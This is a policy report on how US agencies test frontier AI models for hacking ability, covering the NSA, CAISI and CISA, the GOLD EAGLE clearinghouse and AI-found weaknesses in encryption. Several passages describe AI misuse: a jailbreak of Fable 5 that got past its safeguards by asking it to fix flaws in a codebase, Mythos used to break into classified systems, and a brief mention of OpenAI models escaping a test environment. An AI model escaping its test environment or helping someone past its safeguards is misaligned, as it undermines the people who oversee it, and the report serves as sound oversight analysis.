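The main argument against the exemption is that open models most need testing before release, because nobody can recall their weights once thousands of people have copied them. If the NSA finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the developer can still add filters, block users or withdraw the model. Campus Technology makes a similar point, that a downloadable model is easier to evaluate but harder to control.

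Another objection is that developers of closed models may have to wait for the government to test their models, while their open competitors don't. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed AI companies dominating the market than about Chinese competition.

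The exemption is easier to defend while open models are behind. By one estimate, they have taken about four months to match the best closed models at hacking, so an open model might cross a fixed threshold a few months after the first closed one. By then the trusted partners would have had time to fix many of the flaws, but many small hospitals and utilities would not. A short voluntary test before American developers publish weights would be a small burden and could catch the worst cases. The government will have to rely on testing Chinese models after release, whatever the framework says.

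Officials may come to agree. They told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell. They don't seem to have added any as of early December.

### Has anyone used it?

Kosiba said in late August that the NSA wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations were under way with the leading developers. But Kosiba didn't name any participants, and Defense One noted that the remarks didn't show that the pre-release programme was fully working.

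The clearest case came a week later, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. The review was voluntary, he told Axios, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and later to ordinary customers, which fits the trusted-partner idea.

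It is still unclear what kind of review this was. Altman spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which sounds more like CAISI than the NSA. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra reached the company's own "Critical" level for cyber capability, but doesn't mention a government designation. Astra was very probably strong enough to be covered, but nobody has said publicly that the NSA's director designated it or that anyone ran the classified benchmark on it.

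The government had reviewed other models before the framework existed, including GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was also urging Meta to join voluntary reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. The reviews and the request to Meta aren't evidence that a company used the August process. A Commerce Department letter quoted by Fortune (2026), which referred to Anthropic's "Covered Models", isn't evidence of that either. The department wrote it in June, about five weeks before the NSA's threshold was due, and it dealt with the export controls.

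The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, shortly before OpenAI's safety report came out, so the framework doesn't seem to prevent sharing with all foreign governments, unless it didn't cover that model.

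As of early December, the government had not published a list of participants or covered models, and no revised version of the framework had become public.

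## How is the work divided between the NSA, NIST and CISA?

Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST dealt with AI companies and led the unclassified tests, the NSA's AISC did the classified cyber tests, and CISA did no testing. President Trump's June 2026 order put the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in charge of the classified cyber tests and gave NIST only an advisory role. But NIST's center still has its own agreements with AI developers and still tests models.

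### The 2024 design

NSM-25, a White House memorandum, divided the work mainly by whether the tests were classified. AISI was the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and it led the unclassified tests before release, which covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act by themselves. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks. Other agencies were to add "complementary" classified tests in their own fields, which for the NSA meant hacking.

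Both AISI and AISC therefore had to test models for hacking ability. For example, AISI might test a model on ordinary security puzzles while AISC tests it on a copy of a military network. The overlap made some sense because AISI could show the model's developer all of its work, while AISC could use classified information. The memorandum required AISC to work "in coordination with AISI" but didn't specify whether they should plan their tests together or just compare results afterwards.

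AISI was also responsible for telling a developer about a dangerous result, even if another agency had found it. This spared companies from dealing with several agencies, but it would have caused problems when the result was classified. Suppose AISC discovered that a model could find a router flaw that the NSA was keeping secret. AISI could have warned the developer that the model was too good at finding router flaws, but it could not have named the flaw. The developer would then have struggled to check the claim or to know whether new safeguards worked.

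This part of NSM-25 told CISA to give advice rather than test models. CISA was to keep helping others apply AISI's guidance, as Executive Order 14110 and an earlier memorandum on critical infrastructure already required. For example, AISI might write advice on managing the risks of powerful models, and CISA would help power companies and water utilities use it. CISA also had to publish unclassified advice on weaknesses in AI systems with AISC and others. CISA and AISC had already written such advice together in April 2024.

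### The taskforce that brought the agencies together

On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health.

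The taskforce's members were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess risks together and run joint red-team exercises. Sharing the work was sensible because no single agency had all the AI specialists, hackers, weapons scientists and secure computers it required. The taskforce also gave CISA a way to take part in model testing, which NSM-25 had not provided.

NIST has published little about what the taskforce has produced. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part and government evaluators were regularly giving feedback through it, but the taskforce does not seem to have published a benchmark or risk assessment under its own name. NIST's list names the NSA but not AISC. The Center's orders to coordinate with AISI suggest that it is the part of the agency most likely to have taken part.

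### CAISI's agreements with developers

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI remained industry's main contact for testing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

CAISI was renamed in 2026, but its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives it this role. The center also still leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on tests. Trump rescinded NSM-25, but NIST's part of the 2024 division of work continued.

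CAISI can do this work because developers have agreed to give it their models. AISI announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added Google, Microsoft, and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the two older partnerships as "ongoing" under updated terms. CAISI therefore had agreements with five of the leading developers a month before Trump signed EO 14409.

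The companies often provide CAISI with versions of their models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. The NSA would want the same versions for its classified tests.

### Were any of CAISI's evaluations classified?

CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, according to its own announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (NIST). Some were of unreleased advanced models.

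The figure of 40 counts evaluations, so several could be of the same model. It also seems to include tests of models already on sale, because the announcement gives the total just after mentioning both kinds of testing. There is no breakdown by subject, so some of the 40 may have dealt with biology or chemistry and not hacking.

The announcement says that the agreements "support testing in classified environments" and that evaluators from across government "may participate". It doesn't say that any of the evaluations were classified, and it doesn't mention the NSA. The companies may have agreed to allow more than CAISI and its partners have done.

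Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the NSA took part. Anonymous sources told CNN, in a report carried by the local television station KQ2, that the agency already worked with CAISI. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government jobs, says in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that AISC in particular works with CAISI on evaluations, though it relies on press reports for this. Some joint work is therefore likely, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. AISC could have run a full set of hacking tests or only briefly lent CAISI an expert.

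### Pressure on CAISI

CAISI staff had to take down the announcement of the May agreements within days and got no explanation, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). CNN reported that the White House had ordered the deletion and told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was short or partial, because CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in early July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download, so the instruction may have applied mainly to American models.

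CAISI also lost two leaders within four months. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that one had lost the job after four days in April and that the next, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements and why it had been unable to publish some of its assessments.

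CAISI has kept working despite this. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### What changed in June 2026?

Under EO 14409, by contrast, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework for companies. The Federal Register text mentions NIST only once, where it requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" NIST's director during this work. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

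NIST has an even smaller part in deciding which models are covered. The NSA's director makes that decision and must first consult a group of officials that includes the head of CISA but nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department. The director may still ask NIST for advice.

CISA's formal role grew the most. It had no testing task in 2024, and in April 2026 it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the NSA and CAISI had, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Two months later it was one of three agencies in charge of a classified test of such models. But Horizon noted in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. It may help less with testing than by sharing what it knows about how hospitals and utilities set up their networks, though this is a guess.

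The order also expanded CISA's older job of defending civilian government networks. It required CISA to speed up that defence by issuing binding directives, which are compulsory instructions to agencies, for example to fix a certain flaw by a certain date. CISA does for civilian networks roughly what the NSA's director does for national security systems. CISA must also expand programmes that offer AI tools to defenders.

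The Treasury was a more surprising choice, since it had done little work on AI policy before 2026. It is responsible for protecting the financial system, and Horizon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Little is publicly known about which Treasury office does the work or whether it has anyone who can test a model.

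The table compares the two designs. The order leaves out some of the functions listed, so the 2026 column also draws on what the agencies are known to do.

| Function | 2024, under NSM-25 | 2026, under EO 14409 and in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | AISI, as the main contact | CAISI still has this role, but the NSA and the White House also deal with companies directly |
| Unclassified tests | AISI | CAISI, under its own agreements |
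| Classified cyber tests | The NSA, through AISC, in coordination with AISI | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, after consulting NIST and others |
| Setting the threshold | Nobody, because there was no threshold | The NSA's director, on the plainest reading of the order |
| Telling the developer about results | AISI, including other agencies' findings | No single office; the agencies share results "as appropriate" |
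| Protecting infrastructure | CISA helped to apply AISI's guidance | CISA issues directives and helps defenders get AI tools; the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |

Of the changes in the table, the one to who tells the developer is probably the biggest step backwards for companies. In 2024 a developer knew which office would contact it, but now it might hear from any of three agencies or from none. Senator Budd's office read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share results. The wording allows that reading, but the sentence about the director's decision makes more sense as a reference to the threshold.

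The division may be less sharp in practice than on paper. CAISI was probably involved in the government's review of GPT-6 Astra, judging by Sam Altman's remarks about it. The new framework leaves out open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that this raised questions about how the administration would assess their risks. CAISI seems to do some of that work, since it has already tested several of the leading Chinese open-weight models.

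### What is GOLD EAGLE?

EO 14409 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government calls GOLD EAGLE. It is meant to find and fix flaws with the help of AI, so it is separate from the tests of how well models can hack. The two are closely related, though, because a model that finds many flaws in a test could also find them for defenders. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, and somebody has to sort and repair them.

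Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scans so that different organisations don't all search the same software, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps to distribute the patches. Suppose a bank and a hospital group both use a free file-compression program and plan to scan it with an AI model. The clearinghouse could ask one of them to do it, confirm the flaw it finds, and send a single report to the volunteers who maintain the program. Once they had written a patch, the clearinghouse would make sure that the bank, the hospitals and everyone else who needed it heard about it.

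The Treasury leads and houses GOLD EAGLE, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA on setting it up, but the White House's launch announcement (2026) names the Department of War but not the NSA. The NSA could help by checking flaws or warning which ones foreign hackers are already using, though how much of this it does is unknown. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions AISC, and the order gives NIST no part in the clearinghouse.

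GOLD EAGLE was due on 2 July and opened on 14 July. The White House said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but didn't name any participating companies. Two weeks later, the law firm K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the government had not explained how a company could join, how it would protect the flaws that companies reported, or how it would decide which were urgent. Protection matters a great deal because a list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief.

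The clearinghouse also relies on companies sharing this kind of information, which they do partly because a 2015 law protects them from being sued for it. That protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit for the government's records on the programme, quotes a senior official who said at the launch that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. In August the Senate voted to extend the protection until 11 December, but the House's version of the bill contained no extension.

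### Should a civilian agency or the NSA lead?

The administration argued for weeks about how to divide the work before Trump signed the order. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce Department officials and national security aides (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). Commerce officials opposed a White House proposal for an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

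The Next Web reports that a draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate. This is hard to reconcile with the draft that Politico published in May, which was nearly identical to the signed order, so The Next Web may have been describing an earlier version.

OpenAI is the most prominent supporter of a civilian lead. On the day Trump signed the order, it published a policy paper asking for CAISI to oversee the safety of frontier models, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported. The company wanted CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models to be mandatory, but said CAISI should recommend safeguards, "not … approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI benefits from that limit, but it doesn't explain why the company preferred CAISI, because the NSA can't block releases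 under section 3 of the order either.

There are good reasons to prefer CAISI that are unrelated to OpenAI's interests. CAISI already has agreements with developers and experience working with them, and it can publish what it finds. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a June letter that open results help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI work with the agency, not replace it. Some people told CNN that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would also complicate testing.

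Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made a related objection in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He complained that the NSA labels models using "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". This is a fair criticism of the process, but it is about secrecy rather than which agency runs the tests. A company would have just as much trouble contesting the result if NIST ran a classified benchmark.

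The clearest public argument for the NSA came from Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Himes said in May that the agency was "where our real computational brains are" and that it would be "insane" not to give it early access to the most capable hacking tools. Himes did not argue for sole NSA control, and thought the Commerce Department should have a role too. No senior official seems to have made a detailed public case for putting the NSA in charge. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the order's drafting, so it presumably found the case convincing.

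The likely argument for having the NSA run classified tests is that it has the hackers, secure buildings and secrets needed to do them well. CAISI's record also supports this argument. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about the safety of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The companies credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several weaknesses in these models, and CAISI with none.

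Transformer concludes that the United States should strengthen CAISI, and the British example supports this. The British institute is also a civilian body. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it built the hardest cyber range that any government has publicly described. A civilian institute can evidently do this work if it has enough staff and money and the intelligence agencies cooperate.

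The NSA's hacking skills are a strong reason to let it run the classified tests, as it was already supposed to do in 2024, but a weaker reason to let its director decide which models are covered. That decision also depends on how much delay is acceptable and who should get a model first, and hacking skills don't help to answer either question.

CAISI is in a weak position to win back a larger role, partly because a Commerce Secretary can reshape it with an announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. AISC has had a basis in law since December 2024. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would give CAISI one too and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

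## What happened when Anthropic's Mythos was tested on classified systems?

An unnamed official said that American intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, and that it found some within hours. Senator Mark Warner had already claimed that the model broke into almost all of the systems, but the public evidence doesn't show how accurate that is. None of the accounts mentions AISC. The Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models the day after Warner spoke, but probably for a different reason.

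### Warner's claim

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. On 11 June he told a public hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release. His alarming example may be true, but it helped his argument, which is a reason to want a second source.

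Nobody at the hearing was in a position to be that source. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research group AI Now, and none from the NSA.

The remark spread after The Economist quoted it. Social media users claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, which the agency had not done. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* made a smaller change by naming the NSA's systems, where Warner had said "our" systems. That could mean the NSA's, the military's or the whole government's. Rudd has duties in all three areas, so the quote alone doesn't show which Warner meant.

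Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, soon warned against taking the quote literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats.

### What officials said afterwards

On 23 June, an anonymous official described the test in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to secure important software. The model identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

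Finding a flaw does not mean a model can exploit it. A model might notice within an hour that a file server runs a program with a serious flaw, but then need days to write a working exploit. Another layer of protection might also stop it from reaching the files. But the official did not deny that Mythos got in, and the statement does not rule out that the model exploited the flaws later, or that human testers did.

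Joshi then relayed a similar account from a US official, summarised in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). According to this official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Both officials were anonymous, and their accounts support each other only if they are different people. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also pointed out that the Associated Press relied on a single official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the AP.

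The officials are probably right about the kind of exercise, since Mitchell reported in April that other organisations with Mythos were mostly using it to scan their own systems for flaws. It is harder to say how badly the classified systems did. Warner may have reduced a technical briefing to one dramatic sentence, but the officials had an obvious reason to play the result down, and they didn't say how many systems or flaws were involved.

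### Which version did the agencies use?

The tests most likely used Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April. Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, says it was the newer Mythos 5 and attributes this to Warner, but Warner's quoted words don't specify a version. The Associated Press doesn't specify one either.

Judging by the dates, the agencies more likely tested Preview than Mythos 5. Project Glasswing began in April to give people early access to Preview, and the NSA was already using the model that month. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in the same week as Warner's hearing, according to Lawfare. If the agencies had waited for that release, they would have had only two or three days to run the test, report the results to Rudd and have Rudd tell Warner.

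Some evidence points to Mythos 5. Joshi's official said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because they had been using it under Glasswing. The June restrictions covered Mythos 5 but not Preview, so the red teams had presumably moved to the newer model by then. They might have had it before its release, since the US government spent some of the preceding weeks testing the safeguards on its sister model, Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An early test with Mythos 5 is therefore possible, but neither official said there was one.

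### What would show how serious the result was?

Warner's sentence could describe a routine security check or a disaster. The table lists a milder and a more serious possibility for each missing fact.

| Missing fact | Milder possibility | More serious possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The testers already had accounts inside the network | They started outside, with no password |
| Human help | NSA hackers chose the targets and acted on the model's suggestions | The model worked alone after one instruction |
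| Live systems or copies | Copies, with no security staff watching | Working systems, with defenders trying to stop the intruder |
| Meaning of "broke into" | The model found a flaw that might let somebody in | It took control and could read secret files |
| Meaning of "almost all" | Most of a small sample | Most classified systems in the government |
| Human testers' record | They usually get into the same systems, but more slowly | They usually fail |

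The access Mythos had at the start of the test may matter most. The government normally keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so a foreign spy must first find a way to reach them. A test that starts inside skips that step. The result would still be worrying, because a disloyal employee or infected equipment could give an attacker the same access, but it would not mean that anyone with Mythos could break in from home.

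Comparing Mythos's results with those of human testers would show what the model added. Suppose an NSA team normally gets into nine of ten systems in three weeks, or 120 working hours, and with Mythos gets into the same nine in six hours. Mythos has made the team 20 times faster but hasn't helped it get into any new systems. If the team normally gets into only two of the ten, Mythos has helped it get into seven more. Warner's contrast between weeks and hours sounds more like the first case, though nobody has said what the "weeks" referred to.

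When Britain's AI Security Institute first tested Mythos Preview, the model finished a practice network with no defenders in only three of ten attempts. It would be surprising if it had, working alone, taken over nearly every well-defended classified system within hours. It is much more likely that skilled testers who were already inside used it to find serious flaws in most of the systems they tried. Some classified systems may also be old and easier to attack than the British network.

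### Did Warner and the experts disagree?

Warner seems to be the only lawmaker who has publicly described what Rudd said. On 4 August, Warner and four other Senate Democrats sent the administration a letter about its oversight of AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They warned that frontier models could make malicious hacking easier, but their "dramatic example" was the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. The letter doesn't mention Mythos breaking into classified systems. Warner may have accepted the officials' correction, or the senators may have preferred an incident they could discuss openly.

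In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government asking it to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for security work. They had a practical interest in keeping good tools available, but they also knew from experience what the tools could do.

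Their letter was about the restrictions, and they presumably hadn't seen the results of the classified test, so it is weak evidence about that test. It also doesn't contradict Warner. If several models can find the same flaws, restricting Mythos is less useful, but the classified systems are in more danger because more people have a tool that could be used against them.

On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning closer to Warner's view. The alliance said frontier models could sharply change the threat from hackers within months by helping both attackers and defenders move faster.

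### Was this the test that Biden ordered?

No public source links the Mythos test to AISC or to the task in NSM-25. The official cited by the Associated Press spoke of "intelligence agencies", and the official cited by Joshi spoke of the NSA's red teams. AISC might have helped, since it works on AI security and has ties to companies, but that is a guess.

The purpose also differed from that of the 2024 task, which was to measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A red team uses the model as one of its tools for finding weaknesses in its own network. Such an exercise might still produce useful evidence for the 2024 task, especially if the team recorded how long the work took with and without Mythos.

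The task was in force until 5 June, so AISC could have used it as a reason to take part. But Joshi's official said the red teams' authority to use Mythos came from Glasswing, a company's access programme, and did not mention a presidential order. The classified benchmark Trump ordered on 2 June is an even less likely basis, because the agencies had until August to build it.

### The export controls

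At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the day after the hearing, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government had never before used this export-control power on an AI model, according to Protect Democracy, and gave the company ninety minutes to comply.

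Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access, and so did parts of the NSA, even though the directive was aimed at foreigners. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, but one of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

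The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

### Did the test lead to the controls?

Chomsky presents the controls as a response to the test. The order of events fits, but the article's only evidence of a link comes from unofficial sources, who said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model. Other accounts give different reasons for the controls.

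The directive didn't explain the government's concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. It involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set out in law, but said that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases.

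Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but other accounts also point to a jailbreak. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Lawfare, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the possibility of jailbreaks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on 11 June. Warner made his remark the same day, so the timing fits either explanation. The August letter that Warner signed also says the government's concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

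A source told Semafor that the restrictions were "partly" due to suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Both reasons could be true, since a government that suspected Chinese access to one model would probably be less patient about weak safeguards on the other.

If the agencies tested Mythos Preview, the directive was an odd response to the result, because it did not cover Preview. Project Glasswing had by then grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so officials who feared what foreign users could do with Preview had good reason to include it. The quick end to the controls also fits a problem with safeguards or access better than alarm about the model's hacking ability, since Mythos 5 was presumably as good at hacking on 30 June as it had been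 on 12 June.

The test could plausibly still have influenced the decision, though no official has publicly said it did. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so officials who had recently heard what a Mythos model did to classified systems might have taken even a minor jailbreak more seriously.

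## What other evidence is there of the NSA's testing and its effects?

The best-documented case is from December 2026, when the NSA publicly urged the owners of sensitive systems to replace widely used encryption sooner. AI companies had told the government that tests of their unreleased models had found weaknesses in that encryption. But the companies found those weaknesses themselves. The evidence about the NSA's own tests comes mostly from unnamed people, and none of it is specifically about AISC.

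### What the companies told the government

Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Much of the internet's encryption relies on math problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a practical amount of time. RSA, one of the most common methods, uses the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the answer is extremely hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics.

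VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration and the leading developers had been discussing the threat privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

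The administration asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. VandeHei doesn't identify his sources for any of this, so the request to pause is less certain than the public events that followed.

### The week of the warnings

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. There were already rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Some solutions could undermine much of modern encryption.

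On Wednesday the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems now in use. The agency described these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, as a "significant threat". It didn't name a company or an algorithm.

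The guidance told organisations to list where they use vulnerable encryption, assess the risks and decide what to replace first. The NSA was particularly concerned about encryption built into hardware, such as the mechanism a device uses to check that its basic software is genuine. Sometimes the only way to update this is to buy a new device. Buyers should therefore ask for the algorithms in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's approved set for national security systems. Otto (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that CNSA 2.0 already had a deadline of 1 January.

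Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the NSA that night, according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The same day, however, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed there was an undisclosed discovery but also said the threat wasn't immediate.

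Caputo and colleagues reported that these messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how worried to be. The messages are compatible, though, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A spy who records a diplomatic message in 2026 and cannot decrypt it until 2031 still learns something useful if the message is about a long-running negotiation. Replacing the encryption in 2030 would not protect that message.

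On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

### What was found, and what wasn't broken?

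The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing a bug in a program would not remove them. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

The joint statement doesn't specify which kinds of encryption are affected. The best public clue comes from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed on the discovery. In a post quoted by Tsai, Prince told people to assume the discovery applied to anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Much of the internet uses these, but Prince may have been recommending a safe assumption without confirming which kinds are affected.

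A weakness in encryption also doesn't always make an attack practical. If a key would take a trillion years to crack, a discovery that made cracking it a million times faster would be remarkable mathematics, but the job would still take a million years. The real weaknesses may be more serious, since the companies reportedly thought they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power. But nobody has publicly claimed that a model can read today's encrypted traffic.

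The attack that Anthropic announced on 30 November was on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards. The joint statement says the weaknesses in current encryption are unrelated to this attack. So AI had found weaknesses in current encryption and also produced a theoretical result against its replacement. Moving to the new standards still makes sense, because the known attack on them isn't practical. But Otto reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, which is a good reason to build systems whose encryption can be changed again.

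It is also unclear how much the models did by themselves. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries, while the joint statement credits researchers who were testing them. A model that can find such a weakness with little help is more dangerous than one that needs an expert mathematician's guidance, because far more people could use it.

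### Did the NSA's own tests play a part?

This is the clearest public case of the NSA acting because of AI models' abilities. The companies tested their models, found something alarming and reported it, and the NSA told others how to protect themselves. The NSA's many mathematicians presumably checked the discoveries before the agency issued its warning. But there is no public statement that the NSA or CAISI found the weaknesses, or that the classified benchmark was involved.

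EO 14409 calls for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't specify whether these include breaking encryption. Even if they do, a benchmark of fixed tasks would be a poor way to discover an unknown mathematical weakness. To learn whether a model can find something entirely new, testers have to give it an open problem and plenty of computing power, which the companies could do with their own models.

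Because of the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, fell sharply in response.
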